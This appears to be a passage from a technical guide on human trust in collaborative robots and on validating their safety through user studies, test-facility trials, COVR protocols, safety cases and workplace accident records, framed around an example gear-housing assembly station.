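Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known experiment on overreliance on robots, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. Volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room without knowing the purpose of the study. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, for some volunteers, first drove it into the wrong room and round in circles. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the volunteers had come in through.

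All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly. With 13 out of 13 following, the share of similar people who would follow a faulty robot is at least 79%, at 95% confidence. In an additional test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in.

The participants may have assumed that no university would expose them to a real fire. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that it is difficult to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment. Some may have followed the robot because they thought that was their task.

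Participants in later work were more doubtful. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, put 480 online participants in a simulated office with a 40-second countdown. In some versions, the robot had earlier taken a needless detour, or a crowd ran the other way during the emergency. The table shows how many participants followed the robot's directions.

| Guidance and surroundings | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
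|---|---|---|
| Robot leads the way, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Robot leads the way, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Stationary robots point the way, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Stationary robots point the way, crowd runs the other way | 2% | 3% |

*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people rely more on a faulty robot when they feel in danger, perhaps because they shift responsibility to it. The comparison can't establish this, since the experiments also differed in the robot, the building and the participants. Wagner (2024) still maintained in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* that people tend to overtrust robots. Together, the results support the narrower conclusion that seeing a robot fail doesn't reliably make people cautious a few minutes later.

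At the gear-housing station, the integrator therefore can't rely on the assembler to catch the planner's mistakes just because she has seen some before. She may be least likely to catch them when she is busiest. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), participants under a higher mental load trusted the robot more and intervened less often.

### Trust in a robot that talks well

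Much of the research on trust used scripts or hidden operators, which conceal misheard words and slow replies. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, instead let a small social robot run by itself during sessions in November and December 2025. Software that included a language model managed the conversation. Participants first identified one of 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. They then searched technical logs for the location of a missing robot, a problem their own robot didn't have the answer to.

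One version of the robot offered help and encouragement when it inferred that a participant was frustrated, while the other mostly waited for questions. Participants trusted the encouraging version more, but they didn't perform reliably better on the tasks with it, and the difference in trust shrank when communication broke down.

This pilot study had a modest sample, and assignment to the two versions wasn't fully random because some people dropped out. Even so, its result suggests that integrators who add a friendly voice to the station's planner should test whether assemblers notice a wrong step in the plan, since a higher trust score could mean that the assemblers have stopped checking.

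### Perceived and measured safety

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels, while measured safety is what observers and instruments record, such as contacts, distances and forces. The two diverged in an experiment in *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The robot arm used a vision-language-action model, a learned control policy pretrained on a variety of robot tasks, to infer from camera images when a person assembling a radio needed the next part.

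The policy plans 16 small movements at a time. One version carried out four before planning again, and the other carried out 12, which took about 0.8 seconds and made the arm's motion smoother. However, longer plans can make the robot offer a part too early, because some plans in its training data began while the arm was waiting and ended after it had started a handover. The researchers corrected this by steering the arm back to its waiting position until the person seemed ready. In a small check with a motionless person, the 12-movement version averaged seven premature moves in five minutes without the correction and none with it.

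Sixteen participants then assembled the radio with both versions. The version with four movements bumped a participant's hand once in total, and the corrected version with 12 movements did so eight times. Yet the questionnaires on workload, usability and fluency showed no significant difference, and 11 participants preferred the corrected version. They found it smoother and faster, and nobody mentioned discomfort from the bumps.

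Xu and colleagues attribute the bumps to slower reactions. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 40 cm in 0.8 seconds. Each assembly included ten handovers, so the version participants preferred hit a hand in about 5% of them. At that rate, the gear-housing station's 240 handovers a shift would produce about 12 bumps. The participants' preference was reasonable for light radio parts, but it isn't evidence that the same policy would be safe with a casting. To judge safety, a team has to count the contacts and measure their force.

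In *Virtual Barriers in Augmented Reality for Safe and Effective Human-Robot Cooperation* (Hoang, Chan and colleagues, 2021), thirteen participants shared a workspace with a robot arm. They programmed it once through an ordinary screen and once through an augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on the real scene. The arm automatically avoided participants only when they used the headset, and the experimenter never had to stop it then. With the screen, the experimenter stopped it once or twice per participant because of a collision or near collision.

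On average, participants thought collisions were less likely with the headset, but about half rated it slightly worse on this question. Hoang and colleagues suggest that many were unaware of the danger because they had little experience with robots and the arm was white, rounded and slow. Arms sold for collaborative work often have these features, so they may need more warning signals than arms that look less friendly.

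### Signalling the robot's next move

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) tested ways for a four-legged robot to show where it is going. The 78 short test videos used expressive movement, lights, text and sound as signals. In each, the robot gave no signal, one signal, several that agreed or several that conflicted. Each of 210 online participants watched ten videos, predicted the robot's next action, and rated their confidence and their trust in the robot.

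Asking for both a prediction and a confidence rating is a good design because it identifies people who are confident but wrong. At the gear-housing station, an assembler who is sure the offer light means the arm has stopped is in more danger than one who hesitates. Each video had only about 27 viewers, so the experiment is better suited to comparing types of signal than individual videos. The viewers were also looking at the robot, unlike an assembler seating a bearing.

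People may ignore a driverless vehicle's lights and sounds even when they notice them. *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (Howey, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests that suggest people rely mainly on how the vehicle is moving. However, people can misread this movement.

In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026), 111 participants worked with a robot arm that avoided them in four ways, by either speeding up or slowing down and keeping either a short or a long distance. Participants rated the arm as more confident, stronger and smoother when it sped up. Distance made no significant difference to these ratings or to participants' workload.

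Measured safety, however, depends on both speed and distance. Designers can use these findings to make a permitted movement look less hesitant, but they shouldn't use good ratings to justify a higher speed or a shorter distance.

*ReachVox* (2025) tested a virtual-reality (VR) display of the space that a robot arm can reach. The display increased participants' trust and their sense of working safely, but one participant warned that the extra confidence could make people careless. A follow-up experiment could test this by occasionally showing the wrong space in VR and recording whether people still watch the arm.

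### Virtual and physical trials

Howey and colleagues compared the same encounter with a driverless warehouse truck in VR and in reality. Ten factory workers stood still while the truck drove round them at three distances. The workers squeezed a trigger whenever they felt threatened, so the researchers could record the moment of concern instead of asking about it afterwards.

| Truck's path | Trials with trigger use, real | Trials with trigger use, VR | Average time held, real | Average time held, VR |
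|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 75% | 90% | 3.8 s | 6.4 s |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 1.1 s | 1.8 s |
| Widest | 20% | 30% | 0.9 s | 2.4 s |

The workers found the closest path the most threatening in both settings. They generally felt less safe in VR, where they rated the paths 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale and reported that the truck seemed closer and faster. Three felt less safe there even though they knew nothing could hit them.

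VR was less useful for comparing the other two paths, since participants held the trigger longer for the widest path than for the medium one. With only ten participants, one nervous person could have caused that difference. An integrator could use a VR test like this to reject a path that frightens people, but should set the final distance with the real machine.

People with similar scores can also behave differently. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), 28 people guarded computer servers with the help of patrol robots. Half walked around a real campus, and half used a copy of it on a screen. The groups didn't differ significantly in trust, awareness or performance, but with 14 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more,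 so the groups may still have differed.

Participants' strategies clearly differed between the real campus and the screen. On the campus, most participants stayed in the monitoring room, and one described the robots as "glorified security cameras". On the screen, participants patrolled more and tended to describe the robots as assistants. They also reported more mental demand, while those on the campus reported more physical demand. A virtual trial of the gear-housing station could therefore predict the average trust score correctly but still be wrong about where the assembler stands, which the integrator needs to know to lay out the separation distances.

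Augmented reality needs its own tests. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compared five settings, from reality to full VR, with ten participants. Collisions occurred only in the basic augmented-reality setting, at an average of one for every two participants. There were too few to show that the headset caused them, but testing only in reality and full VR would have produced no collisions.

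### Who takes part, and for how long

Many participants are students or other young adults. The average age in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues was 25. In *Mirror Skin* (2025), which measured how quickly people in VR understood which part of the body a robot was going to touch, five of the 12 participants were VR developers. Experienced assemblers may recognize a dangerous movement sooner, but they may also have habits from working with other machines, such as reaching in before the motion has stopped.

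Sessions are also short. Dallas and colleagues' procedure took two hours, and Heron and Lau's took about 30 minutes. Few people get bored with a robot in half an hour, or annoyed enough to cover its scanner. Small samples also make such workarounds harder to detect. If one worker in 20 would bypass a scanner, a study with 16 participants has a 44% chance of including no such worker.

Results from a first session are hard to extrapolate because findings differ on whether people feel more or less safe as they spend time with a robot. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that people felt safer as they got used to a robot during an experiment. In *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), an index of perceived safety fell from 0.88 to 0.83 between two trials for participants who were close to the robot. An integrator should repeat the measurements with the station's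 own assemblers after several weeks, when the novelty has worn off.

### Ethical limits on danger

Researchers can't expose people to a serious risk of injury to see how they react. University ethics boards review experiments in advance, and participants must be free to leave. Some studies also need deception because, as Nayyar and Wagner point out, people who know the true purpose of an evacuation experiment won't respond naturally. The researchers have to explain the deception afterwards, but a realistic fire alarm can still frighten someone who never agreed to it. Employees may also find it hard to refuse a study at their own workplace.

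VR is the most common way to study dangerous situations without putting participants at risk. *Improved Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration with ChatGPT* (2023), an early test of a language model directing a robot arm, used VR partly to protect its 15 participants. Howey and colleagues let workers design their own paths for the truck but ran those paths only in VR, so that real safety distances wouldn't restrict the workers' choices.

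Other researchers still use a real robot but make it less dangerous. The arm in *Legible Shared Autonomy* moved at no more than 5 cm per second, and Hoang and colleagues had an experimenter ready to stop their robot. Both precautions affect the results. A very slow arm gives people time to correct a misunderstanding that would injure them at normal speed, and when an experimenter steps in early, some passes that would have been harmless are recorded as near misses.

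At the gear-housing station, the integrator could replace the casting with a foam copy and have the arm make harmless errors, such as offering a cover when the work order calls for a housing. This would show whether assemblers notice the error and whether they stop the arm or work around the error. They would probably be less careful with foam than with metal, so the trial would not reliably show how close they let a real casting come to their hands.

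## Trials in physical test facilities

A test facility is a hall or pilot factory where a company can run a complete robot installation before putting it into production. Contact measurements and experiments with participants each cover one aspect of the gear-housing station. A facility trial tests the arm, scanner, camera system, planner and people together, with real castings and at working speed.

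### What a facility adds to a laboratory bench

On a laboratory bench, the camera system usually has steady light, a plain background and its own network cable. In a production hall, sunlight moves across the floor, other machines cast reflections on the housings, and the station may share a network with those machines. If heavy traffic delays the stop signal by a tenth of a second, the arm must be another 26 cm away from people.

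The people around the robot also vary. An evening crew may wear different gloves from the day crew, and a visitor on a tour doesn't know that a steady light means the robot is offering an object. Test facility staff can create these conditions deliberately, repeat them, and keep someone beside the station with a stop button, which a factory can rarely do without halting production.

The test facility's floor plan still differs from the factory's. *Guidelines for the development and use of safety testing procedures* (2022), from the European standards body CEN, recommends testing the complete application in its real conditions of use, even when safety depends only on the robot's position. Installers may place the robot slightly differently than the drawing shows. The integrator should therefore run the long trial at the facility and repeat a short version after installation.

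### The EU's testing and experimentation facilities

The EU and its member states jointly fund four networks of facilities for testing AI and robots, one each for farming, health care, manufacturing, and cities. According to the European Commission, each network has a budget of €40 to 60 million. The networks accept products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, which run from a prototype demonstrated in realistic surroundings to a complete, qualified system. They can also support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product while the authorities supervise.

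The manufacturing network, AI-MATTERS, runs from January 2023 to December 2027, according to *AI-MATTERS* by ARENA2036, a participating research campus in Stuttgart. It has 25 member organizations and sites in eight countries: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Denmark, Czechia and Greece. The EU pays half of the €60 million budget and the participating states pay the other half, according to Fraunhofer IPA's *AI-MATTERS as an innovation driver for AI in the European manufacturing sector*.

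AI-MATTERS reports 325 services in a presentation. Many, such as tracking driverless vehicles between a warehouse and the workshop, have little to do with people near robots. Others would suit the gear-housing station better. The Czech site tests robots in a complex industrial setting with precise optical tracking, and the Dutch site helps companies find out whether a task needs one robot arm or two.

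Fees depend on the size of the customer. *AI-Matters*, from the Italian partner Reply, lists discounts of up to 100%, so a start-up or small company may pay nothing. LNE, the French national testing laboratory, restricts the subsidy to start-ups and small or medium-sized companies that are based in the EU and have a prototype. A small integrator could therefore have the station tested cheaply, while a large car manufacturer would probably pay much more to test the same station.

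*Remanufacturing lab* describes the Dutch site in Eindhoven, which TNO, a national research organization, runs with about €8 million in funding for the Dutch partners. The site has a working line for remanufacturing, or restoring used products for resale. Suppliers can develop and test AI and robots there, and integrators can try out a process before installing it for a customer. Its human-robot interaction services include AI support for operators' decisions. Used parts arrive worn, dirty and slightly different from one another, so the line should be a harder test of the station's camera system than a rack of new castings.

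The Danish Technological Institute's *AI-MATTERS* offers three services. A study estimates an AI system's economic potential without physical tests. A test examines a new technology in a generic manufacturing setting and ends in a certification or suitability report. An experiment starts from one customer's requirements and ends in a report on possible solutions and their advantages and disadvantages.

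The test service would suit the camera software, but a certificate from a generic setting wouldn't cover a metal housing passing over this bench. The integrator needs the experiment service for the whole station. The integrator should agree on the pass criteria and access to the raw measurements beforehand, because a report comparing solutions doesn't by itself show that any of them is safe.

### The COVR test protocols

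The Danish institute also coordinated COVR, an EU project on robot safety that ran from 2018 to 2021. Fraunhofer IFF's *COVR* reports that the partners wrote more than 20 protocols (step-by-step test instructions) and funded 60 experiments by outside teams to try them. Each protocol tests a "safety skill", such as keeping a safe distance or limiting the robot's range of movement. The test is the same whatever technology provides the skill, so the same protocol can be used for factory and hospital robots.

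CEN later adopted this approach in its guidelines. COVR's grant also paid for the guidelines, so they are not an independent endorsement. They require the team to set the pass criteria before the test, and they do not cover functional safety. A successful trial therefore shows that the scanner is set up correctly for the station, but not that it meets PL d.

COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* (2021) would suit the gear-housing station. Testers push a dummy on a wheeled platform towards the moving arm at up to 1.6 metres per second. An overhead camera takes at least 100 pictures a second, and a grid on the floor shows how much space remains when the arm has stopped. That space must exceed the allowances for a person's reach and for position errors, which total 40 cm in the protocol's example and 26 cm at the gear-housing station. Testers run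 each case ten times, and all ten runs must pass.

In the example, the sensor and its software take 0.4 seconds to detect a person, and the arm takes up to 0.512 seconds to stop. When the arm moves at 1 metre per second, the required separation is 2.5 metres, compared with 0.94 metres at the gear-housing station. All ten runs passed when the dummy and the arm both moved at 0.2 metres per second, but four of ten failed when the dummy moved at 1.6 metres per second and the arm at 1.2. The manufacturers' names in the example are placeholders, so the figures may be illustrative.

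The arm never came closer than 35 cm to the dummy, so each failure meant it had used part of the reserve. COVR's results form attributes the failures to slow scanning and a long stopping time, but braking can't be the cause because the arm stopped within 0.50 seconds in every run, faster than the calculation assumed. The sensor's delay and the uneven speed of the hand-pushed dummy are more likely explanations.

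Requiring a system to pass ten runs out of ten is a weak test. A system that fails one run in ten has a 35% chance of passing, and that rises to 72% if the team may attempt the full set of ten runs three times without changing anything. The team should therefore record every attempt and repeat the set only after a documented change.

The measured distances are more informative than the number of passes. In the fast example, the remaining space averaged 41 cm, only 1 cm above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Adding about 15 cm of separation would put the average three standard deviations above the threshold.

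The protocol also includes harder tests. In one, the person carries a thin stick, much as an assembler might carry a shaft to the bench. The result depends largely on whether a laser beam happens to hit the stick near its end, so COVR asks for more repetitions. In another, the sensor stands behind the person, whose body hides an arm stretched out towards the robot. The system can pass only if its software leaves enough extra room for the hidden arm. COVR expects a failure when someone walks past the robot and stretches out an arm that the sensor can't see, unless the software always keeps a very large margin.

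### Test centres in the United States, Japan and China

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs robot test beds in Maryland, where researchers develop ways to measure what robots can do. Marvel and Norcross, who described how to build separation monitoring into a work cell, worked there. NIST also designs standard boards with pegs, connectors and gears for robots to assemble. Buyers can use the scores to compare grippers, but the scores don't show whether someone standing beside the robot is safe. NIST doesn't regulate or certify robots.

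Japan's Robot Safety Center in Tsukuba, which opened in 2010, tests service robots for stability, collisions, durability and electromagnetic interference. Manufacturers can use the results when they apply for certification under the standard for personal care robots. Such testing is more useful to a company that sells many identical wheelchair robots than to one building a one-off assembly station, where much of the risk comes from the bench and the workpiece.

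China has built large centres for humanoid robots. The best known opened in Shanghai in January 2025 and has room for more than a hundred robots. Its main purpose is to record training data while people guide the robots through tasks. Thousands of successful repetitions are evidence that a robot can do a task, but they are poor evidence of how it behaves near people unless someone also records its contacts with them and its distance from them.

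An integrator could take measuring methods from NIST and learn from the Japanese centre how to test a standard product. For a single station, the COVR protocols are the most useful starting point because they begin with the risk assessment of one application.

### What completed trials have found

In *Validating Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Valori, Scibilia and colleagues (2021) describe a trial of Stockbot, a mobile robot that checks stock in shops during opening hours. The team placed cylinders in its path at different heights, in two sizes and with six surfaces, including matt black, mirror and transparent plastic. Under the COVR protocol, the robot is expected to stop, but Stockbot plans a way round obstacles, so the testers measured the smallest distance it kept from the cylinders.

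The robot passed, and Valori and colleagues consider it validated for shared public spaces, but they don't report the distances. Mirrors and clear plastic are sensible choices because they can confuse optical sensors, as a reflective apron might at the gear-housing station. But the cylinders didn't move, so we can't tell from this test how the robot responds when a customer steps backwards into its path.

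The same paper reports impact tests in which a UR10 robot arm struck an instrument standing in for the breastbone, the abdomen and the back of the hand. The testers raised the speed in steps of 50 mm per second to find the highest permitted speed for each body part. These steps are too coarse for the worst contact at the gear-housing station, where the highest permitted speed is about 50 mm per second.

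Two AI-MATTERS customers have also completed trials. CASP, a software company, tested an AI module that plans the work of several robots. Futurium's *From Testing to Deployment*, an article on a European Commission website, reports that the module cut reconfiguration time from one or two months to 5.5 hours for minor adjustments. It also reports that the robots avoided all collisions and that the system ran without interruption.

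The article doesn't give the number of runs. Thirty runs without a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of almost 10%, and 300 runs with a rate of 1%. The collisions in question were also between robots, so even a very long trial would not have tested the module's safety near people.

The other customer, Robotizr, makes software that lets operators build robot programs from visual blocks on a tablet. *Robotizr and AI-MATTERS* (2025), by the Italian research foundation FBK, describes a tool that translates these programs into formal models and checks them for unsafe movements and blocks that can never run. FBK calls the results measurable but publishes no measurements.

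Few results from such facilities are published, and most come from organizations that want to attract customers. An integrator therefore can't look up how often similar stations failed, and the fact that a product was tested at a facility doesn't show that it is safe. Before relying on somebody else's trial, the integrator should ask for the protocol, the number of runs, every failure and the software version. Public money pays for many of these tests, so the EU could reasonably require facilities to publish failures without naming the customer.

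### A staged trial for the gear-housing station

The trial should expose people to the station only after the arm has passed the same tests with a dummy. The numbers below are starting values for an integrator to adapt.

| | Dummy | Trained staff | Ordinary workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Dummy on a wheeled platform | Four people who know the station | Twelve assemblers, including newcomers and night workers |
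| Amount | 300 approaches | 1,200 handovers | 8,640 handovers in 36 shifts |
| Arm speed | 0.25 to 1 m/s | 0.25 m/s, then normal speed | Normal speed |
| Workpiece | Real housing | Foam copy, then real housing | Real housing |
| Injected faults | All | Those that only stop the arm | Harmless ones, such as offering the wrong part |
| Pass criterion | At least 26 cm left after every stop | No early release and no contact above the limits | As for trained staff, and nobody restarts the arm from inside the shared space |

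The 300 approaches should cover different speeds, directions, lighting and clothing. If none fails, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such approaches would fail.

Waiting for faults to occur by themselves would take too long, so the team causes them on purpose:

| Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| Camera repeats an old image | Arm stops when the time stamp is out of date |
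| Someone unplugs the scanner | Arm stops and doesn't restart when the scanner is reconnected |
| Stop signal arrives 0.2 s late | Controller detects the delay and stops the arm |
| Planner orders a housing while hands are inside the last one | Controller refuses the movement |
| Force sensor reads too low | Gripper stays closed |
| Power fails during a handover | Gripper stays closed, and a person can push the arm aside |

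The project team is under pressure to finish, so a member of the facility's staff should apply the stop rules:

1. End the stage if the arm touches anyone outside a planned handover, moves after a protective stop without a reset, or drops a real housing.
2. Pause if a participant asks, if the observer can't see the whole shared space, or if the installed software is not the version named in the plan.
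3. After a failure, find the cause, document the change and start the count for that stage again from zero.

During the last two stages, the team should also record where people stand. Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues did this in a shared cell for handling machining pallets (*Considering human/machine interactions*). They listed in advance which areas the worker and the robot should occupy during each step, then compared the list with camera measurements. Frequent differences suggest that the risk analysis doesn't match how people actually work. At the gear-housing station, the recordings might show assemblers walking behind the arm to reach a bin that is missing from the plan.

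Fogliazza and colleagues caution that such differences are only a first hint of danger. Their robot also stopped whenever someone came within 0.5 metres, except during tasks that required closer contact. Any team that uses such a rule should study the exceptions most carefully, because people and robot are closest during those tasks.

If the gripper never opens early in 8,640 handovers, the true rate could still be one in 2,900, or one early release every 12 shifts. Confirming the fault tree's estimate of 12 early releases per million handovers would take about 250,000 handovers without one, or more than 1,000 shifts. The trial is better for finding something the analysis missed, such as a common movement that makes both release tests pass when they should fail.

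### How the results enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. It divides a broad claim, such as "the station is safe for trained assemblers", into narrower claims that evidence can support.

| Claim | Evidence from the trial | Other evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before it reaches someone who approaches | Smallest distance left in 300 approaches | The scanner's performance level and regular brake checks |
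| The arm offers a housing only to empty hands | Missed and false detections in each kind of light | Tests on a separate set of images |
| The gripper doesn't open early | No early release in 8,640 handovers | The fault tree and tests of its sensors |
| Assemblers follow the restart procedure | Every restart in 36 shifts | Observations after several months of use |

The safety case should include failed runs and explain what the team changed. A reviewer who sees only the final successful runs can't tell whether the team corrected a fault or repeated the test until it passed.

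The University of York has published two guides for building safety cases. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS, 2021) covers a single learned component in six stages: defining its role in the system's safety, setting its safety requirements, assembling the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and an argument that the evidence is good enough.

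The safety requirement for the camera system might be to detect both hands within 0.1 seconds in 99.9% of offers, whatever gloves the assembler wears. Most of the facility's results belong to the deployment stage, because they show how the software works with the real camera, computer and lighting. The team can also use the trial's recordings for training or testing, but can't use the same recordings for both.

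SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, 2022) covers the whole system and refers to AMLAS for the machine-learning components. A team using SACE first describes the operating context and the hazardous scenarios. It then defines how the system will operate safely, derives requirements, and examines the design and its possible failures. The team must also show what happens outside the intended context and verify the complete system.

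Teams can easily forget to test how the robot behaves outside its intended context, although such tests are easy to run at a facility. If the safety case assumes normal factory lighting, the team should switch off the lights and check that the arm stops making offers. It can also have a group of visitors walk up to the bench while the dummy stands in for the assembler.

### After the AI component is retrained

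A safety case applies only to the version of the system the team tested. Retraining the camera software to recognize reflective aprons could make it worse at recognizing gloves, so the team can't assume that earlier results still apply. But the team doesn't need to repeat every test, provided the scanner rather than the camera software triggers the protective stop and a conventional controller enforces the limits.

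| Evidence | New camera software | New language model in the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping time and distance | Keep | Keep |
| Scanner stops the arm for the dummy | Keep after a short check | Keep after a short check |
| Camera detects empty hands | Repeat in full | Keep |
| Controller refuses a movement over busy hands | Repeat, because it relies on the camera | Repeat with new kinds of wrong plan |
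| Assemblers notice a wrong part | Repeat with a few people | Repeat with a few people |

If the camera triggered the protective stop, retraining would invalidate the second row too, and the dummy would have to make all 300 approaches again.

Replaying stored recordings is an easy way to begin. The team runs the old and new camera software on the same images and has a person check every disagreement. The team also needs new recordings, because developers gradually adapt the software to a test set they use repeatedly. Replay works less well for the movement predictor and the planner, because a different prediction would have moved the arm differently, and the assembler in the recording would have reacted to that.

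Next, the team should run the new version beside the old one for several shifts, without letting it control the arm, to see how often the two versions' choices differ in current conditions. People's responses to the new version can be observed only when it performs handovers itself, so the team should finish with a short trial involving trained staff and ordinary workers, and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

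Trials don't help if the software later changes without the integrator's knowledge. A language model that runs on a supplier's servers can change overnight, and the planner may then write different steps for the same work order. The contract should fix the model version and give the integrator time to test a replacement. The station should also check the version at every start and run only approved versions. Funding for AI-MATTERS ends in December 2027, probably well before the station's last software update, so the integrator should keep its own dummy, floor grid and recordings.

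## Accident records and experience from use

A facility trial of 36 shifts is too short to reveal an injury that happens once in several years. Accident records span decades of ordinary work, so the integrator of the gear-housing station can use them to check whether the planned tests cover the harms that occur in practice. Most recorded accidents involved older kinds of robot, and many happened while somebody was clearing a jam or making a repair, tasks that the usual tests hardly cover.

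### The American records

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 confirmed deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. Layne, who works at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, found the deaths by searching the national register of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless".

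The register contains seven to nine deaths in each five- or six-year period, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. The risk per robot has probably fallen, but American deaths and worldwide installations are not enough to calculate it.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in employers' reports of severe injuries (amputation, loss of an eye or hospitalization). Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet.

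A third source, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), includes minor injuries. It found 1,076 claims, and in 85% of them the worker missed seven or fewer days of work.

| Series | Cases | Stationary robot | Mobile robot | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (Layne) | 41 | 34 (83%) | 7 (17%) | 0 |
| Severe injuries (Sanders and colleagues) | 77 | 54 (70%) | 23 (30%) | 0 |
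| Ohio claims (Suresh and colleagues) | 1,076 | 937 (87%) | 64 (6%) | 75 (7%) |

Mobile robots account for the largest share of the severe injuries. They may do more harm when they hit someone, or there may have been more of them by 2015. Either way, an integrator who mounts an arm on a mobile base should test for crushed feet as well as crushed hands.

### Collaborative applications in the records

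None of these series shows how often collaborative applications hurt people. Layne thought most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. Suresh and colleagues classed 815 claims (76%) as collaborative, but they used the word broadly, for work such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding.

The robot was confirmed to have no cage in only 336 claims, so at least 479 of the 815 "collaborative" claims involved a caged robot or one whose surroundings nobody described. Many of the injured workers may have been loading an ordinary welding robot, since welders and cutters filed more claims than any other occupation. The 76% figure is therefore not the share of injuries caused by cobots.

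The Ohio claims are more useful as a list of harms that contact tests don't cover. Contact with objects and equipment accounts for 58% of the claims. Overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts or lifting robot components, accounts for 21%, and falls, slips and trips account for 11%. Together, overexertion and falls make up 57% of the costs. That figure is unstable because five falls in construction account for about half the cost of all 114 falls. The integrator should still check how the assembler lifts each housing and where the cables lie on the floor.

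### Maintenance, setup and bypassed safeguards

The descriptions of 24 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study mention maintenance. Seventeen of those 24 give the type, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The true share is probably higher, since the older descriptions contain less detail.

Records from other countries show a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) collects 369 Korean robot accidents from 2009 to 2019. *Une étude des accidents en automatisme* (Dei Svaldi and Charpentier, 2004) describes an earlier French analysis of 54 accidents with automated machinery of all kinds.

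| Record | What people were doing |
|---|---|
| US deaths | Maintenance in at least 59% |
| Korean accidents | Maintenance 43%, installation or preparation 11%, operation 46% |
| French accidents | Normal production 16%; about 80% followed a malfunction or happened during setup, adjustment, maintenance or monitoring |

The Korean figure for accidents during operation is misleading on its own. Lee and colleagues say these accidents happened during abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly or checking whether the products were in order.

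Most tests before deployment follow the normal cycle. The risk analysis has to include cleaning and repair, but the later tests at the gear-housing station would cover the recorded accidents only in part:

| Pattern in the records | Closest planned test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Technician clears a jam and the arm starts | Restart after an injected fault | A head and two hands inside the cell |
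| Worker reaches in to check a part | Dummy approaches the moving arm | Leaning in from an unusual place |
| Colleague starts the machine | Observation of every restart | Pressure to resume production |
| Worker strains her back loading parts | None | Months of repeated lifting |

In a French sample of 457 automation accidents from 1985 to 2000, Dei Svaldi and Charpentier found that another person's action played a part in roughly 15%. In 29% of those, or about 20 accidents, that person was starting the equipment. In another example, a mechanic stepped between two stationary trolleys to help his colleagues, and the line restarted and trapped him.

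The facility trial should therefore include a maintenance stage. Technicians could clear a jammed housing, clean the scanner window and replace a finger pad while a colleague who can't see them tries to restart the arm. The team can begin with a dummy in the technician's place. The station passes only if the arm stays still during every restart attempt.

Newcomers should take part too. One in five of the 457 French accidents happened to someone who had been in the job less than three months. In Ohio, 98 of the claims came from agency workers placed in manufacturing.

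It is harder to establish how often someone had bypassed a safeguard, because the published totals don't separate those accidents from ones where the safeguard never existed. The two problems need different remedies. Lee and colleagues list "access to dangerous places or parts" as the direct cause of 148 Korean accidents (40%), but this can mean climbing a fence or walking through a gap where a fence should have been. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, looked at 43 American cases, 29 of them fatal, and found that inadequate safeguarding was a significant cause.

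Companies have reasons to object to safeguards. In a seminar presentation for the French safety institute INRS, Tihay (2021) listed the limits of collaborative robots that companies would not accept, including reduced speeds that don't fit the cycle time, long safety distances and unwanted stops.

Layne recommends that technicians shut down the power completely and lock it off (lockout) before non-routine work. This would have prevented many of the deaths, but it isn't always possible. A practitioner quoted in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* estimates that about 95% of maintenance tasks after a breakdown need the power on at some point. The integrator therefore has to provide a safe way to work on the powered arm, such as slow movement under an enabling switch, because technicians will invent their own method if the only permitted one makes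 the repair impossible.

### Blaming the worker

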